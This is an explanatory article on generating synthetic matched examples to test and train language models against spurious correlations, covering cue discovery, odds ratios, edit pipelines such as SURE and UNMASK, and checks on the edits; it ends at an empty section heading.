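# Synthetic data for testing and training language models against spurious correlations

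## What a spurious cue is and why test data is generated

A spurious correlation is a statistical link, in a body of data, between a feature of an input and the correct answer, when the feature does not make the answer correct. Language models train on text full of such links and can learn to base their answers on them. A model may rate a restaurant review as positive because it mentions pizza. It may pick option C in a quiz because the prompt adds that a famous professor favours C, an example from *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026). The usual illustration of this fault is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture, as Jiang, Xie and colleagues recount in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024).

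Researchers detect the fault by writing inputs in which the feature no longer predicts the right answer. At first, people wrote most of these inputs by hand. Programs and language models now generate many of them, which is why they are called synthetic data.

### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

Let Y stand for the correct label and A for some attribute of the input. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which presents a system that searches training data for shortcuts, defines a spurious correlation as P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. This condition alone is too broad, because the word "delicious" also changes the probability that a review is positive, and a model should use that word. The attribute must also not determine the label. A spurious cue is therefore a feature of the input that predicts or influences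 the answer without making it correct.

Counting features and labels in the data cannot settle the second condition. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows why with a small grammar that generates reviews of pizza and sushi. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, the dish predicts the sentiment, even though swapping the dish in any one review would not change its sentiment. The grammar can also balance "was" and "wasn't" so that neither word alone predicts the label, even though deleting a "wasn't" still reverses a review's sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task must specify which features should not matter. Those features depend on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that a watery background in bird photographs is a spurious cue for classifying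 birds by their bodies but a relevant feature for classifying them by habitat. A non-causal correlation can also be useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and night-time light, which both follow the moon reliably enough that one could help predict the other.

Some cues are harder to classify, and the standard example is the word "not" in natural language inference. In this task a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradiction (it cannot be) or neutral (it might be). Hypotheses containing "not" often have the label contradiction. A model should not answer "contradiction" whenever it sees the word, but it cannot do the task if it ignores it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022)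 distinguishes such cues from irrelevant ones with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should disregard it. Negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model should use it together with the rest of the sentence.

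All of this concerns the data and the task. A model relies on a cue when its output changes because of the cue. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) expresses the absence of reliance as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where f is the model, z and z′ are two values of the cue, and X(z) is the text as it would have been with the cue at z and everything else unchanged. The paper uses "spurious correlation" to mean the model's dependence itself. This common usage causes confusion, because correlation in the data and reliance by the model do not always match when both are measured.

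Ravuru and Srivastava measured both on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. They found ten surface patterns that correlated with a label, had a language model remove each pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, and checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. A classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and one built on its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of contradiction were about ten times as high with that pattern as without it. The counts of nine and six may be somewhat too high, because the edits often removed several patterns at once and could not keep everything else in the text the same. The unused pattern is more informative than the counts because it shows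 that a strong correlation in the data is a reason to test a cue but does not establish that a model has learned it.

### Why an ordinary test misses the fault

In a numerical version of Eisenstein's two-dish example, a training set holds 500 reviews of pizza, 450 of them positive, and 500 reviews of sushi, 450 of them negative. Half of the reviews are positive, so P(positive) = 0.5, while P(positive | pizza) = 0.9. Using the dish as the cue, with pizza predicting positive and sushi predicting negative, gives the correct label for 90% of the reviews.

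Suppose a model has learned to use only the dish, answering "positive" for pizza and "negative" for sushi. Its accuracy on any test equals the share of items in which the dish agrees with the label. An ordinary held-out test is a random sample of the same collection, so that share is again about 90%. The table compares this model with one that uses the opinion and gets 90% of reviews right regardless of the dish, and with a mixture that uses the dish on a quarter of reviews and the opinion on the rest.

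| Model | Ordinary test (cue agrees in 90%) | Balanced test (50%) | Reversed test (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the dish only | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Follows the dish on a quarter of items | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Reads the opinion | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If a model follows the cue on a share r of items, chosen without regard to whether the cue is right, and reads the rest with accuracy c, its score on a test where the cue matches the correct answer in a share q of items is rq + (1 − r)c. When q and c are both 0.9, the score is 0.9 however much the model relies on the cue, and a larger test drawn in the same way would only measure that score more precisely. Changing q makes the score depend on r, so the model's reliance on the cue can be detected.

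Training has the same problem because the standard objective minimises average error. Jiang and colleagues explain that nothing in this objective refers to the cue, so a model can lower its average error by using a strongly predictive cue as well as by any other means. The resulting errors fall on the rare combinations of label and cue. The dish-only model gets every positive sushi review and every negative pizza review wrong. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination where it does worst, is 0%.

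Collecting enough natural reviews of good sushi to balance a test may be slow. Editing existing reviews is quicker and yields matched pairs, in which the two inputs are meant to differ only in the cue or only in what decides the answer. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing" is a label-preserving edit, because the cue changes and the correct answer stays the same. Changing it to "the pizza was greasy" is a label-flipping edit, because the correct answer changes and the cue stays the same. The dish-only model fails in both cases, since it switches its answer after the first edit and keeps it after the second. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the corresponding checks invariance tests and sensitivity tests. A test builder generally wants both, since a model that answers "positive" to everything passes every invariance test. Label-preserving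 edits are often unavailable for a cue like negation, because removing "not" tends to change the correct answer.

### Early work, 2018 to 2020

The modern history begins with inference data written by crowd workers. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It correctly labelled 67% of the SNLI test set and 52% to 54% of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores 34% to 35%. The workers had fallen into habits, such as negating the premise to write a contradiction and adding a purpose clause to write a neutral sentence. Some habits may have come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines used "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of that label.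 Patterns like these, which come from how the data was made and give away the answer, are called artefacts.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, then tested whether trained models follow one such pattern, word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Among the examples in MultiNLI's training data where every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, they counted 2,158 labeled as entailment and 261 that were not. The pattern therefore held in 89% of cases, close to the figure in the toy example, and 133 of the 261 exceptions contained a negation that a model could use as another shortcut. They generated their test set, HANS, from templates. In one pair, the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. Four models that scored well on the ordinary test were almost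 always right on HANS when the overlap pattern gave the correct label. When it gave the wrong label, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%.

Part of that collapse may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap, because HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in the training data, such as the passive voice. When Joshi and colleagues later tested RoBERTa-large on high-overlap pairs without entailment, the model scored 56.2% on pairs from HANS but 93.6% on pairs from MultiNLI itself.

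Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and inference pairs so that a different label became correct, with no unnecessary changes. BERT, trained on the original inference pairs, lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on pairs with a revised premise. The paper also used the revisions as training data, but later work disputes the results. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked dataset authors to make small edits to their own test items, mostly ones that changed the correct label. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on these edited items, called contrast sets. Gardner and colleagues caution that a contrast set can show that a model fails on examples similar to the original,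 but a good score cannot confirm that the model handles all such examples correctly, because nobody can write them all out.

### Why programs and language models took over the writing

Cost is the obvious reason to generate test data. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.65 for each revision, which took four or five minutes, and spent $10,778 to obtain roughly 11,500 usable items. They also spent four weeks inspecting the film reviews by hand. Gardner and colleagues estimated that expert editing takes about a person-week per thousand items. These costs are manageable for one dataset and one round of edits, but testing a dozen cues means paying for edits for each one.

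*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. It tests whether the style or file format of a document affects the answer. The study paired 1,000 questions with 100 documents each and defined 13 kinds of edit. At $0.65 per revision, having people revise every document once would cost $65,000, and making all 13 kinds of edit would cost $845,000.

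Programs also give control over what the examples contain. McCoy and colleagues generated 10,000 examples for each heuristic they tested, and chose the vocabulary so that every noun was a plausible subject for every verb. This prevented a model from using a different shortcut, rejecting a hypothesis because it sounds odd. But templates produce stiff sentences, and keyword swaps miss anything not on the list. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues thought label-flipping edits were very hard to automate, because in most cases the editing program would already need to be able to do the task. Language models can now do many such tasks, which removes much of that obstacle but introduces their mistakes into the data. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 machine-written edits that a second model had approved, 94 had kept the correct label.

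Tests now extend beyond inference. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that language models can tie a sentence pattern to a subject area. One model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" Other studies plant cues in the later stages of a model's training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers to example prompts. Preference training uses judgements of which responses are better, either directly or through a reward model, a second model that learns from those judgements to score responses. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares fine-tuning with two direct preference methods, setting the spurious share of the data at 10% or 90%.

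### The steps of a pipeline

Projects differ in their details but follow a common sequence of steps, and the study of retrieved documents by Yang and colleagues illustrates most of them.

1. The builder lists cues that might sway the model. Yang and colleagues chose five families: writing style, human or machine authorship, sentence order, file format, and metadata such as dates.
2. A program or a language model generates matched examples. Fixed rules can turn a document into JSON, while a change of style takes a language model.
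3. A checker verifies the edits. Here a language model judged whether each version of a document entailed the other, and a text search confirmed that the answer string had survived.
4. The builder scores the model on the pairs, for instance by its robustness rate, the share of pairs on which the correctness of its answer does not change.
5. An audit looks for artefacts in the finished data. A common tool is the partial-input baseline, a classifier that sees only part of each item, like the one that Gururangan and colleagues gave hypotheses without premises.
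6. The builder trains the model on matched examples.
7. The builder tests the model again, including on held-out cues, which are kinds of cue that the training left out.

Generated data may introduce a new spurious cue even when a team carries out every step. If a language model writes all the positive sushi reviews and people wrote the rest, machine phrasing predicts the positive label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* warned that both human and automatic rewriters may introduce new spurious cues when told to avoid a particular one.

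The other doubt is whether the training transfers. A model that has learned to disregard the dish may still follow the professor's hint, and it may do well on generated reviews without improving on the ones that customers write. If the same generator produced the training and test items, a higher score after training does not establish transfer, because the model may have learned patterns specific to that generator. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that an earlier study reported dramatic gains in accuracy from fine-tuning on synthetic data but did not investigate whether they came from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts.

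## Deciding which cues to test

A test reveals reliance only on the cues its builder thought to include, so the list of cues limits every later step. Builders take their lists from expert knowledge, the errors a model makes, or the statistics of its training data. These sources turn up different cues, so a builder who uses only one should know what it leaves out.

### Lists from expert knowledge

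Yang and colleagues listed cues to test in retrieved documents by asking how two web pages with the same content can differ. Their framework, SURE, groups the cues into five families with 13 subtypes. Style covers simple and complex wording. Source covers paraphrases by a strong language model and paraphrases by the model that will answer the question. Logic covers three ways of ordering the sentences: at random, in reverse, and as a language model would arrange them. Format covers JSON, HTML, YAML and Markdown, and metadata covers the date of a page and the site it came from.

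Most of these entries come from earlier research or from the way retrieval works. For example, the list has a logic family because retrieval systems cut documents into chunks and may return the chunks in any order. For style and source, Yang and colleagues also ran a small statistical test. For each question, they gathered similar documents that all contained the answer and ranked them by how probable the correct answer became when the model was given each one. They then compared 2,658 top-ranked documents with 2,658 bottom-ranked ones. For Mistral-7B, the two groups differed significantly in readability, variety of vocabulary, sentence complexity, length and perplexity (how hard a text is for a language model to predict). For Llama-3.1-8B, they differed in all of these except readability. Such a difference is enough to put a cue on the list, but real documents differ in many ways at once,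 so the test does not show which difference mattered.

A page's date matters when the question is who holds an office now, but it should not change the answer to who wrote a novel. Yang and colleagues kept dates on the list because their questions rarely depend on time.

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) sorted cues from the literature on text classification into three classes, with seven types in all. Occurrence cues are a particular term, any of a set of synonyms, or any member of a category such as countries. Style cues are formal or casual wording, or the manner of a particular author. Concept cues are present when the text discusses some other subject or expresses an opinion about it. For example, a reviewer's praise for a beer's aroma may predict the rating for its feel in the mouth without determining it.

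The scheme helps because a model can resist one type of cue and follow another. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8b on Yelp reviews in which a cue went with high ratings, then tested it on reviews that kept this link and on reviews that reversed it. Macro F1, an average over the ratings that runs from 0 to 1, was lower on the reversed test by 0.10 when the cue was the word "honestly", by 0.01 when it was any of 15 phrases with that meaning, and by 0.25 when it was formal versus casual wording. A list of cues limited to words would have missed the effect of formality, which was the largest of the three.

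### Turning an entry into an operation

"Style" is too broad to test directly, so the entry has to name a change that a program or model can make, as in these examples from the two schemes.

| Entry | Operation | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple style | Rewrite the document in short sentences and basic vocabulary, keeping its meaning | Language model |
| JSON format | Put the title and the text into a template with two fields | Program |
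| Date | Write a timestamp from before or after the model's knowledge cutoff into the page's HTML header | Program |
| Single term | Put "honestly" at the start of a randomly chosen sentence | Program |
| Category | Open the review with a sentence that names the country or city where the reviewer wrote it | Program |
| Author's manner | Rewrite the review as Shakespeare or as Hemingway | Language model |
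| Concept | Join a review of a beer's aroma to a review of its feel in the mouth | Program |

Zhou and colleagues also made the strength of their cues adjustable. At full strength, the program inserts "honestly" into none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. It multiplies these shares by a number λ between 0 and 1, so a lower λ gives a weaker cue. For the reversed test, it reverses the shares, so one-star reviews get the word most often. For the category cue, the test sets name countries and cities that never appeared in training, so a model can follow the cue only if it has learned the category itself.

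The operation used to produce a cue is always narrower than the cue itself. For example, "formal" in practice means whatever Llama2-70b writes when prompted for formal language. Zhou and colleagues say that they have no reliable way to measure how closely a rewritten review matches the intended author's style, and that rewriting may change the correct rating of a middling review.

Instead of editing a cue into images, researchers can search for real photographs that already contain it. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) did this to test models that take both images and text. It used GPT-4 to list things that often appear near an object and an object detector to find those things in photographs, then compared the model's answers with and without them. Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in 83% of pictures with unusual settings, such as a warehouse.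 Using real photographs avoids badly made edits, but a street differs from a warehouse in more than one respect, so the gap cannot be attributed to a single cue. Hosseini and colleagues also had to drop candidate cues such as sunlight, which the detector cannot easily detect.

### What experts leave out

Experts miss the cues they do not think of, a limit that Yang and colleagues acknowledge for their own taxonomy. For example, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that three familiar problems persisted despite earlier work on them: length, overconfidence and sycophancy (a preference for answers that agree with the user). They also found two new problems, a preference for the style of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of the answers.

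A language model can propose candidate cues in place of an expert, and can propose more than a person would. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did this for decisions on job interviews, loans and university admissions. For each task, a language model read 30 sample applications and, without seeing the tested model's answers, suggested attributes that might affect the decision. It also wrote instructions for adding and removing each attribute. A second model rejected 42% of the candidates because the edits changed something else. The remaining candidates went through a paired significance test, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of attributes tested.

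The procedure found effects of gender and race that people had already documented by hand, and some effects that they had not. Two Gemma models approved loan applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the tone was formal, and 4 to 5 points more often when the applicant seemed proficient in English. Arcuschin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether such a factor is legitimate. They wanted only cues that models do not mention in their reasoning, so they discarded any that a model cited. Someone building a general list would want to keep those. The procedure's basic weakness is still that it does not test attributes the proposing model fails to suggest.

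### Lists from a model's errors

The builder can avoid guessing which cues to test by collecting items that the model got wrong and looking for what they share. SpuriVerse, a benchmark of questions about images, was built this way.

How well it works depends on how heavily the model relies on the cue. On the 1,000 reviews of pizza and sushi, the dish-only model makes 100 errors, all on good sushi or bad pizza, so anyone who sorts them will see the pattern. The model that follows the dish on a quarter of the reviews also makes 100 errors, but only about 33 are on good sushi or bad pizza. The others are ordinary misreadings that hide the pattern. If the dish agreed with the label in every review, the cue would cause no errors.

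Strong models make few errors to sort, at least on familiar data. Ravuru and Srivastava tried a training method that gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong. They couldn't use it on a set of online comments because BERT misclassified only about 3% of them, too few for the method to work with.

For reward models, researchers can start from scores instead of wrong answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs of responses that one reward model had scored, generated possible explanations for each preference, and used edited responses to filter them. Six explanations remained, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured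 responses with redundant spacing, a cue few experts would have thought to list.

### Lists from the statistics of the data

Given access to the training data, a program can look for features that correlate with a label before anyone trains a model. The simplest method ranks words or word pairs. A common measure, local mutual information, multiplies how strongly a word points to a label by how often the two occur together. This measure favours frequent words, as Jaimes (2025) notes in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, which uses the logarithm of the frequency to reduce the effect.

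Word counts cannot capture a relation between two texts, such as a hypothesis being much longer than its premise. They also need to come from the data the model trained on. Shaib and colleagues call their results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the dataset in which they found the correlation.

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, is a more thorough version of this approach. It combines a language model's suggestions with statistical tests on the data, then checks whether a trained classifier relies on what the tests found. The process for inference ran as follows.

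GPT-4o processed 5,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI in batches of 40, without their labels, and generated up to five surface patterns per batch. This produced 625 candidate patterns. Each had a description and a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. One line checks whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Running the code over a whole dataset requires no further model calls and always gives the same result.

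Merging candidates with near-identical descriptions left 395. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then compared what each line of code did with its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After two rounds, 301 remained. Another merge removed candidates that both had similar wording and selected mostly the same pairs, which left 172.

The program then split the data 70 to 30 and used the larger part to test every pattern against each of the three labels, 516 combinations in all. It used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a link at least this strong would be if pattern and label were unrelated. With 516 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 26 false findings. The program therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the accepted links should be false on average. A link also needed an odds ratio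 of at least 1.5 and had to pass again on the held-out 30%. Finally, the program removed patterns that barely predicted the label, and patterns present in over 90% of a label's examples, which may be part of what the label means. It scored the rest on strength, frequency and precision, and kept the top ten.

### Reading an odds ratio

The odds ratio compares the odds of a label when the cue is present with the odds when it is absent. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages Ravuru and Srivastava published for the 1,500 held-out pairs, 500 of which are contradictions.

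| Cue | Contradictions | Other labels | Odds of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| The same cue absent | 495 | 999 | 0.50 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 158 | 140 | 1.13 |
| The same cue absent | 342 | 860 | 0.40 |

Dividing 5.0 by 0.50 gives an odds ratio of about 10 for the first cue, close to the published 10.01. The odds ratio for negation is about 2.8, close to the published 2.86. The first cue looks much stronger, but it occurs in only six of 1,500 pairs, while negation occurs in about 300. One more pair with the first cue and a different label would reduce the cue's odds ratio to about 5. The first cue still ranked first because the score weighted strength, frequency and precision equally.

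### From correlation to reliance

To find out which of the ten cues a classifier relied on, Ravuru and Srivastava first looked at examples where the cue was present but its associated label was wrong. All ten cues made BERT and RoBERTa more likely to give that wrong label. Something that accompanies the cue could still have caused this, so they then asked GPT-4o to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The program checked that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the edited text without being shown the intended label. A cue counted as confirmed if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points, at a significance level of 1%.

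Of the nine cues confirmed on BERT, six also passed on RoBERTa. Three of these were versions of word overlap, with drops of 11 to 15 points. The others included negation and the long hypothesis. The three that passed only on BERT were all linked to contradiction.

The tenth cue, with the odds ratio of 10.01, failed on both classifiers, but its test had only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. With so few pairs, the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Removing the cue lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing negation did (7.9 points). Ravuru and Srivastava read the result as a sign that the classifiers do not use the cue, but it is safer to conclude only that the test did not show that they do. The three cues that failed only on RoBERTa are better evidence that a correlation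 can go unused, because the drops there were under 3 points.

Sentiment classification served as a check on the method. On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the statistical filter picked out words like "terrible" and "superb", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Thirteen of these patterns occurred often enough to test. Removing them while keeping the opinion moved BERT's probabilities by less than 1 point on average, so BERT relied on none of them. Statistics alone would have flagged all these words as suspect, although they express the opinion itself.

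On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, all ten cues passed the same check, by contrast. Removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. But an insult is a fair reason to call a comment toxic, so a cue is not spurious just because the check confirms that a model relies on it. Somebody who knows the task still has to go through the list and judge which cues are spurious.

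### Training with the mined cues

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the cues to repair the classifiers. They used a standard method that retrains only the last layer, on data that balances every combination of label and cue. People normally have to mark which examples contain the cue, but here the lines of code marked them. Six of the ten CivilComments cues contained words for social groups, and together they covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, missing only male and female.

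With these groups, BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. The published figure for the same method with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%. BERT's result varied by about 2 points between training runs, so the mined groups matched the hand-labelled ones but did not clearly beat them. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

A simpler list, the ten single words most associated with a label, did worse under this method. The words were all insults and named none of the eight identities. They gave 64.8%, or 68.2% when they first went through UNMASK's statistical filter. Another method trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only the cues, so that the classifier gains little from learning them. With that method the single words did better, reaching 69.3% against 66.0% for UNMASK's cues. The classifier trained with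 UNMASK's cues was more accurate on harmless comments that mention any of the eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones, because the training had weakened the link between identity and toxicity too much.

On natural language inference, retraining the last layer did not help. A variant of the second method, which also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label, raised accuracy on HANS, the test of word overlap, from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. BERT still failed most of the HANS items in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it, improving only from 1% to 19%.

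### Preference data, and what the code cannot express

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery steps, without testing a model, on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses in six parts. In the part on staying on topic, responses of more than 300 words had about six times the odds of being rejected. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for being preferred. In the safety part, the odds ratio was 161 for a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information, and every response with that pattern was preferred. Refusing may well be the right answer to such a request, so this pattern could reflect the task itself rather than a shortcut. Another pattern, the names of the Harry Potter houses, clearly comes from the topics that happen to be in the benchmark. None of these figures shows that a reward model has learned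 the cue.

None of the 95 candidates passed in the part on following precise instructions. Either the data contain no surface cue or the code could not express it, and the statistics cannot show which. Code can count words, bullet points and headings, but it cannot test for a condescending tone or a change of subject. Similarly, Zhou, Xu and colleagues note in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* that earlier research often neglected concepts because datasets carry no labels for them. UNMASK would miss cues such as formal tone, which Arcuschin and colleagues found to affect loan decisions.

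The edits can remove more than the cue they target. In one published example, the premise says that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may, since "no one knows" the style. The edited hypothesis says that they "cannot", since the style is "unknown". This edit removed four of the ten cues, which is why Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured effect as an upper limit for a single cue. The edited sentence is also still a negation, but it passed the check because "cannot" is not on the program's list of negation words.

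Mining is cheap enough to repeat. A full run on inference, including the edits, cost $9.54 in model fees. The discovery steps cost about $3 with an open-weight model in place of GPT-4o, and eight of the ten final cues overlapped with the original ten.

### Choosing among the candidates

Any of these methods can produce more cues than a team can test thoroughly. Once someone has removed the legitimate ones, the choice depends on how much the model relies on a cue, how much harm that reliance does, and how often the cue appears in real use.

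Ranking cues by reliance can give a different order from ranking them by harm, as Yang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show. The figures below come from questions the model could already answer unaided, paired with documents that contained the answer.

| Change to the document | Correctness unchanged | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple style | 83.0% | 7.8% | 9.2% |
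| HTML | 84.5% | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| JSON | 88.3% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

Simple wording changed the most outcomes but improved accuracy slightly, while HTML changed fewer outcomes and lowered accuracy by about 8 points. A team that cares about accuracy would therefore test HTML first, while a team that needs the same answer from equivalent documents would start with style. Simple wording turned 7.8% of answers from right to wrong, and gains on other answers don't correct those errors.

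Frequency can change the order again. Suppose a system receives a fifth of its documents as HTML and the rest as JSON. Over 10,000 questions like these, HTML would lead to about 160 fewer correct answers and JSON to about 180 fewer, although JSON does far less damage per document. Many systems convert web pages to plain text before the model receives them, and in those systems neither format matters. The counts should therefore come from logs of the system in use. Frequency in the training data is a poor substitute because it reflects how people collected the data rather than what users will send.

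## Generating matched examples and checking the edits

Once a builder has chosen a cue, they can use a program to edit it by a fixed rule or have a language model rewrite the text. This choice affects how much control the builder has over the difference between the two inputs of a matched pair, and which faults to look for afterwards.

### Rules and language models as editors

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a library of text edits, each with a name and a fixed definition, so that two studies using the same edit change a text in the same way. Its 63 rule-based edits, which include adding extra spaces, changing capitals and rewriting dates, gave identical output in repeated runs. The median edit took 24 microseconds, so a rule can edit 100,000 short texts in a few seconds. Another 16 edits call a language model to paraphrase a text or change its tone, and Tran does not guarantee that these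 will give the same output each time.

Rules and templates work for cues that code can insert or rearrange. Changing cues that run through a whole passage, such as formality or reading level, requires a language model, which may also drop or add facts.

Rule-based edits can also change a text's meaning. Tran used a language model to compare 313 texts with their edited versions. The model rated the meaning as unchanged in every case for edits to layout and padding, but in only 74% of cases for edits to words, such as typos and synonyms.

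Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, combined the two methods to get product reviews with and without negation. A language model proposed replacing one phrase with another, such as "doesn't work" with "fails", and a program then made the replacement by exact match. The rest of the review stayed exactly the same, which is hard to guarantee when a model rewrites the full text.

### A label-preserving pipeline

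Yang and colleagues used both rules and models to edit the passages in SURE, their test of retrieved documents. The test has 1,000 questions with 100 Wikipedia passages each, and Mistral-7B could answer half of the questions from memory. They used rules to change the format, the metadata and most of the sentence orders. Llama-3.1-70B rewrote passages to vary their style and source, except for the paraphrases that had to come from the model under test.

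Suppose the question is "Who designed the Halden Bridge?", the answer is Marta Lind, and one retrieved passage reads: "The Halden Bridge crosses the Orsa River. Marta Lind designed it. It opened in 1931, after six years of construction." The table shows invented results for seven of the edits.

| Edit | Edited passage | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple style | "The Halden Bridge goes over the Orsa River. Marta Lind designed it. It took six years to build and opened in 1931." | Kept |
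| Complex style | "The Halden Bridge, a design by M. Lind, spans the Orsa River; its inauguration in 1931 concluded six years of construction." | Dropped: "Marta Lind" is missing |
| Paraphrase by a strong model | "Marta Lind designed the Halden Bridge, which crosses the Orsa River and opened in 1931." | Dropped: the six years are missing |
| Paraphrase by the tested model | "Marta Lind designed the famous Halden Bridge over the Orsa River. It opened in 1931 after six years of construction." | Dropped: "famous" is new |
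| Reverse order | "It opened in 1931, after six years of construction. Marta Lind designed it. The Halden Bridge crosses the Orsa River." | Uncertain: "it" now comes before the bridge |
| JSON | The title in one field and the unchanged passage in another | Kept |
| Date | The unchanged passage in an HTML page with a timestamp in its header | Kept |

Two checks produce these results. In the entailment check, a language model reads the original as the premise and the edited passage as the hypothesis, then the other way round. The pair stays only if the model answers "entailment" both times. An edit that adds a fact, such as "famous", fails when the original is the premise, and an edit that drops a fact, such as the six years, fails when the edited passage is the premise. The prompt makes the two directions slightly less distinct, since it tells the model to answer "entailment" if the passages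 "are paraphrases", which doesn't depend on their order.

The other check is a text search for the answer. If the original passage contained the answer, the edited one must contain the same string, because SURE later marks a response as correct by looking for that string. The edit also must not add an answer that the original lacked. For example, if the original passage about the bridge never named its designer and the rewriting model added "Marta Lind" from memory, SURE drops the pair.

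When the edit adds metadata such as a date, the unedited version should be in the same format. Comparing a dated HTML page with plain text would mix the effect of the date with the effect of HTML. Yang and colleagues appear to have used undated HTML pages, since both models were almost exactly as accurate on the unedited half of these pairs as on HTML documents.

Each kind of edit started with 100,000 passages, and the checks left these numbers of pairs:

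| Family of edits | Pairs left, per kind of edit | Of these, passages containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 79,203 | 10,359 |
| Source | 84,013 | 12,477 |
| Sentence order | 90,838 | 13,311 |
| Format | 98,714 | 15,178 |
| Metadata | 98,797 | 15,359 |

Having a model rewrite the passages eliminated far more pairs than using rules to change their format. At least 15,359 of the original passages contained the answer, so the style checks removed at least 32% of those, but less than a fifth of the passages without it. The passages with the answer are the useful ones, because a model nearly always fails on the others, with or without the cue.

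The remaining passages were also slightly easier. On questions it already knew, Mistral-7B was right on 73.0% of the unedited passages kept after the style checks and 70.8% of those kept after the format checks. Comparing style with format therefore partly means comparing different sets of passages. Using only the passages kept for every kind of edit would remove that difference but leave fewer pairs.

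### A label-flipping pipeline

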